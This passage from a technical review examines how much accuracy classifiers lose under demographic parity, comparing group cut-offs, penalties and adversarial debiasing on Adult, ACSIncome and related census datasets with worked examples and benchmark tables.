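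A weight of 5 closed 83% of the gap and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, one of the best adversarial results on this dataset. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap by another 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points. At that weight, the error rate for women works out at about 12.4%, which is worse than the 11.3% from predicting no for every woman. Most of the extra loss therefore seems to come from an adversary that was too strong. The paper gives one figure per weight and no spread across runs, so the small difference in gap between weights 5 and 50 may be due to chance.

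### The most accurate classifier under parity

Suppose we knew each person's true probability of having a high income, given everything in their record. The most accurate rule would predict a high income for everyone with a probability above 0.5. If the rule must also satisfy demographic parity, the most accurate version still ranks people by this probability within each group, but uses a different cut-off for each group.

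Take 100 women and 200 men, roughly the proportions in Adult:

| True probability of a high income | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 140 |
| 0.05 | 75 | 0 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, 10% of the women and 30% of the men get a yes. The parity gap is 20 points, and on average 252.5 of the 300 predictions (84.2%) are correct.

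We can close the gap by giving more women a yes or more men a no. Changing the prediction for a woman at 0.45 loses 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 correct predictions on average. It also narrows the gap by a full point, since there are 100 women. Changing a man at 0.55 loses the same 0.1 but narrows the gap by only half a point, since there are twice as many men. The cheapest way to parity makes the changes in order of their cost per point:

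| Change | Gap afterwards | Correct predictions lost | Lost per point of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 women at 0.45 get a yes | 15 points | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 men at 0.55 get a no | 10 points | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 women at 0.35 get a yes | 5 points | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 women at 0.25 get a yes | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Now 25% of each group gets a yes. The total loss is 5.5 correct predictions, so accuracy falls by 1.8 points to 82.3%. Closing the last quarter of the gap loses five times as many correct predictions as closing the first. Moving only the women's cut-off would lose 9 correct predictions, and moving only the men's would lose 14. No other set of changes reaches parity with a smaller loss, because the change with the next smallest loss, at 0.65 for men, loses 0.6 correct predictions per point.

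Zhao and Gordon's theorem would not show this cost either. The base rates here are 32.5% for men and 17.5% for women, so under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 15%. They already add up to 29% before any change.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove the general rule. When men start with the larger share of yes predictions, the best cut-offs are

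Men: 1/2 + t / (2 × men's share of the population)

Women: 1/2 − t / (2 × women's share of the population)

(One corollary in the paper omits the 2, but the theorem it comes from includes it.) The smaller group's cut-off moves further because each change in that group narrows the gap more. The number t is also the marginal loss of accuracy. At t = 0.18, closing one more point of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.18 points. In the example, t = 0.18 gives cut-offs of 0.635 for men and 0.23 for women, which produce the same predictions as the last row of the table.

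Because the gap only shrinks as t increases, a program can reach a chosen gap by starting at t = 0 and increasing t until the gap is small enough.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that the best possible trade-off curve is convex, so removing each further point of the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as removing the one before. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each person, whether to use the most accurate classifier with a 10-point gap or the most accurate one with no gap. This mixture has a gap of at most 5 points and an accuracy halfway between the two. The best classifier with a 5-point gap must be at least that accurate, so reducing the gap from 10 points to 5 can't lower accuracy more than reducing it from 5 to zero.

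*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022), an earlier version of this work, calculates the curve for artificial data with known probabilities. The best possible accuracy is 78.2% with a gap of 30 points, 77.2% at 20, 75.5% at 10 and 73.5% at zero. Successive 10-point reductions in the gap therefore lower the best possible accuracy by 1.0, 1.7 and 2.0 points. Logistic regression trained on 20,000 examples, with a separate cut-off for each group, came within 0.2 points of these accuracies.

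### Using cut-offs as a yardstick

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real people, so in practice the cut-offs apply to a trained model's scores. This is called post-processing, and it takes almost no compute once the model is trained. Xian and colleagues prove that the extra error, compared with the best possible classifier under parity, is at most twice the average distance between the scores and the true probabilities. If the scores are off by 0.02 on average, the extra error is at most 4 percentage points. That bound is too loose to measure the unavoidable loss of accuracy on Adult precisely, but it is a reason to make the starting model as good as possible.

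The largest test of post-processing is Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They trained 1,000 models for each of five American Community Survey tasks, including ACSIncome and ACSEmployment. The models used four ordinary kinds of classifier, alone or combined with five fairness methods that act before or during training, each with 50 random settings. Cruz and Hardt then took the model with the most accurate scores and varied its cut-offs by group. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others, within 95% confidence intervals.

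Their paper also identifies two errors that make complicated methods look better than they are. Studies often compare a method that leaves some disparity with post-processing that removes all of it, and they often give the new method a better underlying model. "Unprocessing" addresses the second error by taking a model trained for fairness and choosing new group cut-offs for accuracy alone, which shows how accurate the model's scores would be without the fairness constraint. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Its advantage there came from these better scores, which post-processing could then use at any level of fairness.

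Cruz and Hardt aimed for equalized odds by race, not demographic parity, and they included no adversarial method. The theory behind cut-offs is at least as strong for demographic parity, so a similar result is likely, but their experiment doesn't establish it.

Zeng and colleagues tested demographic parity by sex on Adult in 2022. They call their cut-off method FairBayes. All the methods below used a small network with 32 hidden units. Each figure is an average over 20 runs on the same split of the data, followed by the spread across runs. The penalty uses a smoothed estimate of the parity gap itself.

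| Method | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FairBayes | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| Penalty on a smoothed parity gap | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 5.4 ± 1.9 |
| Adversary | 78.4 ± 2.8 | 7.2 ± 8.5 |
| Another post-processing method | 84.8 ± 0.2 | 11.0 ± 0.9 |

The methods ended at different gaps, but we can compare them at equal gaps by mixing the two post-processed models. Using the model in the last row for a random 48% of people and FairBayes for the rest gives a gap of 5.4 points and 84.0% accuracy, the same as the penalty. At the adversary's gap of 7.2 points, a similar mixture would be 84.2% accurate, almost 6 points better than the adversary. A well-chosen cut-off for each group should do at least as well as a random mixture, and the paper's trade-off curves show FairBayes ahead of both other methods.

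FairBayes is also much faster, because it trains only one model. It took 67 seconds to produce a curve with 50 levels of parity. The penalty took 1,415 seconds for ten levels, and the adversary took 2,279.

More recent results also suggest that cut-offs are hard to beat on Adult. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) compares FairBayes, a cut-off method, with three methods that act during training, none of them adversarial. It scores each trade-off curve by the area between the curve and the corner with low accuracy and a large gap. On Adult, FairBayes scored 0.785 and the other three scored between 0.649 and 0.755. With five runs and standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07, its lead over the next-best method is uncertain.

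The new method in that paper scored 0.801, slightly higher than FairBayes but again within the spread. It keeps the same group cut-offs but trains the network's features to move people's scores closer to the cut-offs that parity requires. On COMPAS, a smaller dataset of criminal records, FairBayes scored 0.760 and one method that acts during training scored 0.841. Applying cut-offs to an ordinary model is therefore a strong baseline for Adult, but a different model can sometimes do better.

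### How much accuracy the two families waste

Any trained model with a small remaining gap also gives an upper limit on the accuracy loss from parity, because changing a few more predictions can close the gap. Zhao and Gordon's model with an adversary weight of 5 lost 0.9 points of accuracy and left a gap of 3.2 points. Changing the predictions for 3.2% of the women, or about 1% of everyone, would close it. Each change loses at most one correct prediction, so exact parity would lower accuracy by at most about 2 points in total.

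The same calculation for the UK government centre's constrained model from the previous section, which lost 1.5 points and left a gap of 1.3, gives a limit of 1.9 points. FairBayes, at 83.2%, is about 2 points below the 85% or so that an ordinary network usually gets on Adult. These results come from different programs, and the first two rely on single figures with no spread, so their agreement is encouraging but approximate. With current models, parity by sex on Adult probably need not lower accuracy by more than about 2 points.

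By that standard, around 7 of the 9.2 points the adversary lost in the 2023 comparison by Han and colleagues were avoidable. The two penalties that got closest to parity in the comparison by Liu and colleagues lost 3.2 and 3.8 points, of which perhaps 1 or 2 were avoidable in each case. The best adversarial run by Begley and colleagues was about as good as FairBayes, so adversarial training can come close to the standard.

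On ACSIncome, with sex as the protected attribute, the penalty on mean scores lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and left a demographic parity gap of 1.0 point. Closing that gap would change the predictions of less than 0.5% of people, so full parity should lower accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The adversary in the 2023 comparison lowered it by 3.4 points, of which at least 2 were probably avoidable. We can't tell from these figures how much of the penalty's own accuracy loss was avoidable, because the 1.2-point limit is calculated from the penalty's result.

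### Ways to get the cut-offs wrong

Group cut-offs are simple, but choosing them badly can make post-processing look worse than it is. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's version, ThresholdOptimizer, on eight tasks, including income prediction by race with American Community Survey data. With the demographic parity setting, the gap on that task appeared to grow for two of the three classifiers. For gradient boosting, the kind of method XGBoost uses, it went from 30.2 to 37.3 points.

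This happened because the measured gap was the difference between the highest and lowest shares among all racial groups, and a few of those groups were tiny. One had only five people in the test data. Among groups with at least 30 people, the gap for gradient boosting fell from 30.2 points to 7.8. Accuracy dropped by 3.5 points or less, but some of that loss came from pursuing a different goal, not from parity. Narla had the program choose cut-offs for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, while the original models used the ordinary cut-off.

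Choosing the cut-offs on the same records that trained the model can also widen the gap. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, nearly memorises its training labels, so its scores are far more certain on those records than on new people. On one of Narla's small education datasets, this increased the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7.

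Even with separate records, small groups limit how closely cut-offs can achieve parity. If a group has 360 people in the sample and 20% of them get a yes, chance alone makes that share uncertain by about 2 percentage points. Xian and colleagues prove that this kind of error shrinks with the square root of the size of the smallest group, and gaps remained in their tests with many groups and income categories.

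Meeting several fairness criteria at once requires more than one cut-off per group. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) choose a target for each group's rates of correct and incorrect yes predictions, then reach it by randomly mixing cut-offs. On ACSIncome, they report meeting approximate versions of three criteria, including demographic parity, with an accuracy loss close to the smallest possible.

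### When the classifier cannot use the protected attribute

Using group cut-offs requires knowing each person's protected attribute, and Zhao and Gordon point out that many real applications don't have it when the decision is made. Even where it is available, using it may be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. A hiring program with a cut-off of 0.635 for men and 0.23 for women would therefore face obvious legal problems.

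Classifiers trained with a penalty or an adversary can work without the attribute, so comparing them with group cut-offs holds them to a standard that can use more information. A fairer standard is the best classifier that never sees the attribute, which Menon and Williamson derive in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017). Its cut-off varies with how likely a person's record is to belong to a man. In a form that matches the earlier example, it is

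Cut-off = 1/2 + λ × (probability that the record belongs to a man − men's share of the population)

Suppose two thirds of the people are men and λ is 0.4. The cut-off is then 0.63 for a record that certainly belongs to a man, 0.23 for one that certainly belongs to a woman, and 0.43 for one that is equally likely to belong to either. When the other features reveal sex completely, this rule makes the same decisions as separate cut-offs for men and women. If they reveal less, the rule must treat some men and women alike, and parity may reduce accuracy more.

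On Adult, a classifier without access to sex probably has to lose only a little more accuracy than one with access. The dataset's household relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so sex is easy to infer for most married people, who make up a large share of the high earners. The minimum loss is still higher without access to sex, so the previous section may slightly overestimate the wasted accuracy of methods that don't use it.

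A classifier that isn't given sex as an input can still treat people very differently because of it. In the 300-person example, the only probability of a high income found among both men and women is 85%, and everyone with that probability gets a yes. If each probability came with a distinctive kind of record, a classifier could reach the same parity with the same loss of accuracy without using sex, by predicting yes for records with a 25% chance of a high income and no for those with a 55% chance. With real records, the inference is sometimes wrong, so a woman whose job, hours and family situation resemble those of a typical man would face the higher cut-off meant for men.

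## Why does the cost change with the protected attribute and the dataset?

How much accuracy a model loses under demographic parity depends first on how large the parity gap is without a constraint. For the *FFB* benchmark, Han and colleagues trained an unconstrained network ten times for each combination of dataset and protected attribute, with a new random split and seed each time. The table gives the average parity gap in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs.

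| Dataset | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Recommended for fairness tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.67 ± 0.69 | 12.23 ± 0.72 | Yes |
| ACSIncome | 9.10 ± 0.31 | 9.81 ± 0.39 | Yes |
| KDD Census | 3.61 ± 1.60 | 1.35 ± 1.17 | No |
| ACSEmployment | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 1.42 ± 0.35 | No |

Halving the gap by sex means removing 8 points on Adult but only 0.3 on ACSEmployment. Han and colleagues advise against using KDD Census and ACSEmployment because the starting gap is too small, or varies too much between runs, to show whether a debiasing method works. On KDD Census by race, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the gap itself, so a single unconstrained network might start with almost no gap. They also advise against two other American Community Survey tasks and two small banking datasets. They call this their own recommendation and add that the right fairness measure depends on the application.

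The gap on KDD Census is small in percentage points, but the model selects men about four times as often as women, compared with three times on Adult. Someone who cares about ratios could reasonably keep the dataset.

### How much do base rates explain?

Parity gaps partly reflect real differences in the labels. Han and colleagues don't list base rates by group, but their other results are enough to estimate them. If a group has base rate b, then

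Share of yes predictions = b × (share of positives who get a yes) + (1 − b) × (share of negatives who get a yes)

A positive is a person whose recorded label is yes. The shares of positives on the right follow from the published accuracy, the differences in error rates and the F1 score, which combines the fraction of yes predictions that are right with the fraction of positives the model finds. For Adult by sex, this calculation gives 31% and 11%, which matches the data file. For Adult by race, it gives 26% and 12%, about what we would expect if the benchmark compares white and Black people.

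The next table lists these base-rate differences alongside two measures from the benchmark, all in percentage points. The base rates for KDD Census come from Le Quy and colleagues, who compare white people with everyone else. The published error-rate differences don't show which group has the higher rate, so the ACSIncome estimate is a range. For race on the two American Community Survey tasks, the range is too wide to be useful.

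| Dataset and attribute | Difference in base rates | Distribution gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 19.8 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| Adult, race | about 14 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| KDD Census, sex | 7.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| KDD Census, race | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 12 to 17 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| ACSEmployment, sex | about 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Within a dataset, differences in base rates explain well why the parity gap varies by attribute. On Adult, the difference in base rates is about 30% smaller by race than by sex, and the parity gap is 27% smaller. Both are also smaller by race on KDD Census. So we don't need to assume any special property of race or sex to explain why the parity gap is larger by sex in both datasets.

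Base rates explain the parity gap much less well between datasets. The difference in base rates between men and women is nearly the same in KDD Census and ACSEmployment, but the parity gap is six times as large on KDD Census. Something else must explain why the predictions on ACSEmployment differ by less than 1 point between the groups when their base rates differ by about 8.

### Features that reveal the attribute

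The networks in *FFB* don't receive the protected attribute as an input. If they did and fitted the data well, each group's average score would be close to its base rate, and the distribution gap would be at least as large as the difference in base rates. Without the attribute, the gap can appear only if other features differ between the groups. The shortfall between the first two columns of the table is therefore a rough measure of how much of the difference in base rates those features don't capture.

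On Adult by sex, the distribution gap is almost as large as the difference in base rates. One reason may be that the household relationship column has separate "husband" and "wife" values, which reveal sex. The American Community Survey has a similar column, but Ding and colleagues document that it uses a single value for a spouse, "Husband/wife". On ACSIncome, the distribution gap is only about half to 70% of the difference in base rates, though occupation and weekly hours still carry a good deal of information about sex. ACSEmployment leaves out both features because they would reveal whether someone is employed. Its main features are age, education, marital status, disability and family situation, which are much less informative about sex.

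The predictions on ACSEmployment fit this explanation. The model predicts employment for about 53% of each sex, including about 88% of the people in each sex who have a job. But among people without a job, it wrongly predicts employment for about 28% of one sex and 18% of the other. Putting these numbers into the formula gives base rates of 42% and 50%, presumably for women and men. A woman and a man with the same age, education and family get the same score, even if the woman is less likely to work. This produces near-parity in the predictions but unequal error rates. A study of equalized odds, which compares error rates, would find substantial disparity in this dataset.

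The benchmark also happens to test how much sex helps the model's predictions, because sex can presumably stay among the inputs when race is the protected attribute. On ACSEmployment, average precision, which measures how well the scores rank people, is 85.6% when race is protected and 83.1% when sex is. On Adult and ACSIncome, the difference is less than 0.2 points, so other features can stand in for sex when a model predicts income.

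Features that reveal a person's group don't explain the contrast between sex and race on Adult. No column identifies Black people the way "wife" identifies women, but the distribution gap by race is about 90% of the difference in base rates. Education, occupation, hours and marital status can reproduce a group difference without identifying anyone's group. Merging "husband" and "wife" into one value in Adult and retraining the network would test the effect of those words directly for sex. Neither Han and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues tried this, so the effect remains a guess. Adult and ACSIncome also differ in year, class balance and occupation codes, and any of these could contribute to the difference in their results.

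Features that reveal the protected attribute may also reduce the accuracy loss. As the previous section explained, a classifier that can infer sex can imitate separate cut-offs for men and women, which achieves parity with the least loss of accuracy. Race is harder to infer on Adult, so closing each point of the gap should reduce accuracy more. In practice, parity by race has usually reduced accuracy less than parity by sex, probably because group sizes have a stronger effect.

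### Group sizes

The parity gap is a difference between shares, so a group's size has little direct effect on it. Size matters for the cost. As in the previous section, changing predictions only in the smaller group gives an upper limit on the accuracy that parity has to take from a model:

Limit = parity gap × smaller group's share of the people

In the Adult dataset, the smaller racial group is 9.8% of the people, so the 12.23-point gap between the groups can be closed while lowering accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

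| Dataset and attribute | Ratio of group sizes | Smaller group's share | Parity gap | Most accuracy that parity needs to take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 1 to 2.1 | 32.5% | 16.67 | 5.4 points |
| Adult, race | 1 to 9.2 | 9.8% | 12.23 | 1.2 points |
| ACSIncome, sex | 1 to 1.1 | 47.1% | 9.10 | 4.3 points |
| ACSIncome, race | 1 to 1.6 | 38.2% | 9.81 | 3.7 points |
| KDD Census, sex | 1 to 1.1 | 47.9% | 3.61 | 1.7 points |
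| KDD Census, race | 1 to 8.1 | 10.9% | 1.35 | 0.1 points |
| ACSEmployment, sex | 1 to 1.0 | 49.3% | 0.60 | 0.3 points |
| ACSEmployment, race | 1 to 1.6 | 38.6% | 1.42 | 0.5 points |

These limits are loose, because changing the least certain predictions first loses much less accuracy. On KDD Census by sex, predicting a low income for everyone gives a tighter limit of about 1.2 points. The table still shows the effect of group size. On Adult, the gap by race is about three quarters of the gap by sex, but the limit by race is less than a quarter of the limit by sex, mostly because of the size of the smaller group.

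The measured accuracy losses mostly fit this pattern. In the 2023 comparison by Han and colleagues, the fairness penalty reduced accuracy more for sex than for race on Adult, ACSIncome and KDD Census. The difference was modest on ACSIncome, where accuracy fell by 0.85 points for sex and 0.65 for race, as we would expect from groups of similar sizes. But on all three datasets the penalty also closed a larger fraction of the gap for sex, which would by itself increase the accuracy loss. Adversarial debiasing followed the pattern only on Adult. On ACSIncome, it lost more accuracy for race, even though the limit for race is lower, so the extra loss probably came from training rather than parity.

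On Adult, the accuracy cost is lower for race than for sex, but we can't tell how much of that difference comes from group size, because the starting gap is also smaller for race. KDD Census has the same problem. ACSIncome is the only one of the four datasets where the two starting gaps are large and nearly equal, but its racial groups don't differ much in size. To isolate the effect of group size, a researcher could randomly remove women from ACSIncome until men outnumbered them nine to one, then measure the cost again.

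This arithmetic doesn't account for the noise that a small group adds to training and to the measured gap. Because of that noise, parity by race on Adult may be hard to reach or verify, even though it should reduce accuracy only slightly.

### Class balance and the $50,000 cut-off

Class balance, or how common each label is, affects the parity gap when scores are turned into decisions. On KDD Census, only about 6% of people have high incomes, so few scores exceed 0.5 even in the higher-scoring group. The distribution gap by sex is 5.2 points, but the parity gap, which is the difference in the rate of yes predictions, is only 3.6. By race, the distribution gap is 3.3 points and the parity gap is 1.4. In the benchmark's version of ACSIncome, 41% of people are above the income line, and the parity gap by sex is slightly larger than the distribution gap.

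KDD Census and ACSIncome differ in nearly every way, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the income cut-off. Ding and colleagues (2021) ran a better test, using the actual incomes in their reconstruction of Adult. They kept the people and features fixed and moved only the cut-off, from $6,000 up to about $70,000. At each cut-off, they trained gradient-boosted trees and applied three methods for reaching demographic parity, one acting before training, one during and one after.

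The usual income threshold of $50,000 was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. It was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so nearly nine in ten Black people and women in the dataset have the same low-income label. A logistic regression that is right 85% of the time overall is right for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people. A model can do well on these groups just by predicting a low income almost every time, even though models often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

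Reaching parity reduced accuracy significantly more with an income threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A study that uses only the standard Adult task will therefore probably understate the accuracy loss on a task that divides the same people more evenly. None of the three methods uses a fairness penalty or adversarial training, but the difficulty comes from the task, so those approaches should also lose more accuracy at the lower threshold, though the size of the difference may vary.

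Demographic parity reduces accuracy more when the income cut-off is near the middle of the range, partly because men's and women's base rates differ more there. Suppose the logarithms of men's and women's incomes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. With 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women above $50,000, the women's mean is about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the cut-off moves to the sample median, about 60% of men and 32% of women are above it, and the difference in base rates grows from 20 points to 28. A median cut-off also leaves more accuracy to lose, because always predicting the same label is right only half the time.

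So even the cut-off experiment can't separate class balance from base rates, because moving the cut-off across two overlapping income distributions necessarily changes both.

As the cut-off rose, enforcing demographic parity with the method that acts during training also led to steadily larger violations of equality of opportunity. At the highest cut-offs, so few people had a positive label that the confidence intervals for equality of opportunity were too wide to compare the methods.

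### States and years

Ding and colleagues repeated the test on ACSIncome for each state, measuring the gap between white and Black people. Adjusting the decisions by group lost less than 1 point of accuracy in some states and close to 5 points in others. The method that changes the data first reduced the gap by 10 points in some states and barely moved it in others. A study of a single state could therefore find a small or a large loss of accuracy for the same method, depending on the state.

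Ding and colleagues also found that a model adjusted to satisfy parity in one state often no longer satisfied it in another, and that its accuracy could rise or fall. This is a practical concern for anyone who trains a model on one region's records and uses it in another.

They also compared one national model with a separate model for each state:

| Approach | National accuracy | National gap | State-by-state accuracy | State-by-state gap |
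|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Data changed before training | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Decisions adjusted after training | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | 0.6 points, reversed |

Ding and colleagues correctly note that fitting models state by state improves accuracy while keeping parity, but the unconstrained models improve by about the same amount. Parity therefore lowers accuracy by about as much either way, 2.5 points nationally and 2.6 state by state. The middle row shows that a method can lose 3 points of accuracy and still leave nearly the whole gap in place.

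The year the data came from made much less difference than the place. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but their parity gaps stayed almost constant, so a model that satisfied parity in 2014 still did in 2018. However, the comparison covers only a short period, with no recession or major change in the labour market.

The racial gap in how often a model correctly identified high earners was larger on 2018 data than on 1994 data, even though the 2018 dataset had over 30 times as many people. An unconstrained model on the reconstructed Adult file, from 1994, correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a difference of 11.5 points. On the 2018 data, the difference was 14.8 points. Some of the increase may reflect where the $50,000 threshold falls rather than a change in the groups' positions, because inflation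 had made that income much more ordinary by 2018.

### Exact and approximate parity in California

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, October 2026) uses California incomes to examine more closely how much of the loss in predictive performance comes from closing the last part of the gap. The study predicts the logarithm of a person's income rather than whether it exceeds a threshold, so it reports R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for, instead of accuracy.

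Besides exact parity, they study approximate parity, which lets any two groups' predictions differ by up to a chosen amount ε. One distance they use is the distribution gap, measured here in units of log income. Another, W₂, squares the differences before averaging, so it gives more weight to large ones.

The method starts with an ordinary model and ranks the predictions within each group. At each rank, it moves the groups' predictions towards each other. Suppose that the person at the median has a prediction of a in group 1 and b in group 2, and that the groups make up shares r₁ and r₂ of the population. Exact parity needs one common value m at that rank. The extra squared error is

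r₁(a − m)² + r₂(b − m)²

This is smallest when m is the weighted average r₁a + r₂b, which leaves r₁r₂(a − b)². Averaging over all ranks gives the full cost:

Extra squared error at exact parity = r₁ × r₂ × D²

Here D is the original W₂ distance between the groups. Allowing a remaining distance of ε replaces D² with (D − ε)².

This formula includes two of the causes discussed above. For the same distance D, r₁r₂ is 0.09 when the groups are in a ratio of 1 to 9 and 0.22 when the ratio is 1 to 2, so the cost of parity is about 2.5 times as high for the 1 to 2 ratio. Because the distance is squared, closing the first half of a gap adds a quarter of the total cost, and closing the second half adds the rest. Classification follows a different formula, but the cost per point also rises as the gap shrinks.

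The data are 2018 American Community Survey records for 207,019 California adults with positive incomes. The model uses nine features, including sex, occupation and place of birth. Race is not one of them, but the adjustment made afterwards requires each person's race. Wang and colleagues first compared white people with everyone else. The unadjusted model had an R² of 0.5817 and a distribution gap of 0.187, so predicted incomes at the same rank in the two groups typically differed by about 20%.

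Exact parity lowered R² by 0.0078, or 1.3% of its value, and removed more than 90% of the gap on new data. Some of the gap survived because the adjustment was based on one sample and tested on another. With a tolerance of about half the original gap, the model recovered 61% to 62% of the lost R², while the formula predicts about 73%. Part of the shortfall arises because the study skips the ranking step at its endpoint, which by itself raises R² slightly there.

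With three groups (white, Black and Asian people), exact parity lowered R² by 0.0099, or 1.7%, and cut the largest gap between any two groups by 71%, from 0.279 to 0.082. The largest gap was between Black and Asian people at every tolerance, even though white people made up about three quarters of the sample. White people's predictions therefore probably lie between those of the other two groups. If so, comparing white people with everyone else averages a group with higher predictions and a group with lower ones, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Most debiasing studies in this field reduce race to two groups, so they may understate both the racial gap and the accuracy lost by closing it.

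The small losses in California are falls in R², while the costs of 2 or 3 points that Ding and colleagues found nationally are falls in accuracy. These measures are on different scales, so the results don't contradict each other. Each California result also comes from a single split of the data, without survey weights. The study's repeated simulations also show the shape of the trade-off, so the evidence for that shape is stronger than the evidence for the third decimal of R².

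### The same dataset with different starting gaps

Two papers can use the same dataset and protected attribute but start from very different parity gaps. The table gives this gap for the unconstrained network in three studies, including the one by Liu and colleagues.

| Dataset and attribute | *FFB* | 2023 comparison | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.67 | 21.84 | 16.52 |
| Adult, race | 12.23 | 19.27 | 13.47 |
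| ACSIncome, sex | 9.10 | 9.14 | 10.26 |
| ACSIncome, race | 9.81 | 9.57 | 10.06 |
| KDD Census, sex | 3.61 | 4.75 | – |
| KDD Census, race | 1.35 | 2.64 | – |
| ACSEmployment, sex | 0.60 | 5.49 | – |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, the gaps are 12.23 and 19.27 points, with standard deviations across runs of 0.72 and 0.59. The accuracies differ by only 0.3 points, so the difference in gaps can't be seen from accuracy alone.

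Part of the answer for Adult may be how the networks score people. A well-fitted network should have a mean-score gap close to the difference in base rates, which is 19.8 points by sex, but the network in the 2023 comparison had a gap of 25.9. By race, its distribution gap was 20.0 points, although base rates differ by about 14 at most under the two usual groupings. So this network separated the groups by about 6 points more than their recorded incomes do, both by sex and by race. Both studies report using 45,222 people, so missing records are an unlikely cause. The feature encoding, the network or the length of training could each be responsible, and the papers don't give enough detail to choose between them.

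For ACSEmployment, a more specific possible explanation is that the network received each person's sex as an input. That might produce the 5.49-point gap. The network's mean-score gap was 6.7 points, close to the 8-point difference in base rates. Its average precision was 85.3%, closer to the 85.6% in *FFB* when race was the protected attribute and sex could remain an input than to the 83.1% when sex was excluded. This explanation would account for all three numbers, but both papers describe their inputs as leaving out the protected attribute, so the earlier code would have to differ from its description.

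The choice of sample also affects the gaps. The version of ACSIncome in *FFB* probably covers only California, because it has 195,665 people, close to the 207,019 that Wang and colleagues kept for that state, and its racial groups have the same ratio as white and other people there. The 2023 comparison gives the nationwide size, but it may have used the same smaller file, since its gaps are very close to those in *FFB*. Ding and colleagues found a racial gap nearly twice as large on this task, 17.7 points, when they used data for the whole country and compared white people with Black people only.

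Han and colleagues built their benchmark partly because of this problem. They compared the accuracies that several well-known papers reported on Adult and found a spread of 17 percentage points, which they attribute to differences in data preparation and splits. Some of the spread must also come from the papers' methods, which balance accuracy and fairness differently.

These choices change how much accuracy a model should have to lose to reach demographic parity. On ACSEmployment by sex, closing a gap of 0.60 points should require losing at most 0.3 points of accuracy, and closing a gap of 5.49 points at most 2.7. On Adult by race, the limit rises from 1.2 points to between 1.9 and 2.7, depending on which people are counted in the smaller group. Even 2.7 points is only about half of the 5.5 that adversarial debiasing lost on Adult by race in the 2023 comparison, so the larger starting gap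 can't explain all of that loss.

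## How repeatable are the results, and does tuning change the ranking?

A network trained twice on the same records rarely makes the same predictions. Training starts from random parameters and processes the records in random order, and most studies also choose at random which records to hold back for testing. If chance alone can change the parity gap as much as a debiasing method does, we can learn little about the method from one run. Tuning can also affect the comparison, because a batch size or learning rate that suits one method may worsen another's results.

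### A benchmark of 45,079 runs

*FFB*, a benchmark by Han and colleagues, trained 45,079 models in 14,428 hours of GPU time, or about 19 minutes per model. On tabular data such as Adult, every method used the same data preparation and network, which had two hidden layers of 256 units. Within a dataset, only the fairness weight and the random seeds changed. For demographic parity, the benchmark compared three penalties (mean-score gap, mutual information and HSIC) with two adversarial methods, LAFTR and one whose adversary receives the classifier's output as input.

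They also needed a rule for when to stop training. Accuracy and the parity gap can be at their best at different times, and stopping at the smallest gap could mean choosing a moment when it was small by chance. Their rule shrinks the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and stops training when the rate reaches about 0.00001. The paper gives two versions of this schedule. In one, the rate starts at 0.01 and drops to a tenth every 50 steps, so training ends after 150 steps. In the other, it starts at 0.001 and halves every 50 steps, which would take 350. The first is probably right, because the paper's list of settings gives 150 steps. A "step" is probably a full pass through the data, because a later study with the same code trained for 150 passes.

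Accuracy settled during training, but the parity gap kept fluctuating and varied much more between runs than accuracy did. The gap became stable once the learning rate was very low. LAFTR had the steadiest fairness results. For the penalties, a larger fairness weight usually meant a smaller gap, except on a dataset of online comments, where changing the weight had no clear effect. HSIC had the best balance of accuracy and fairness overall.

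The results for the adversary that receives the output were scattered and did not form a trade-off curve, and increasing the adversary's weight did not reliably narrow the gap.

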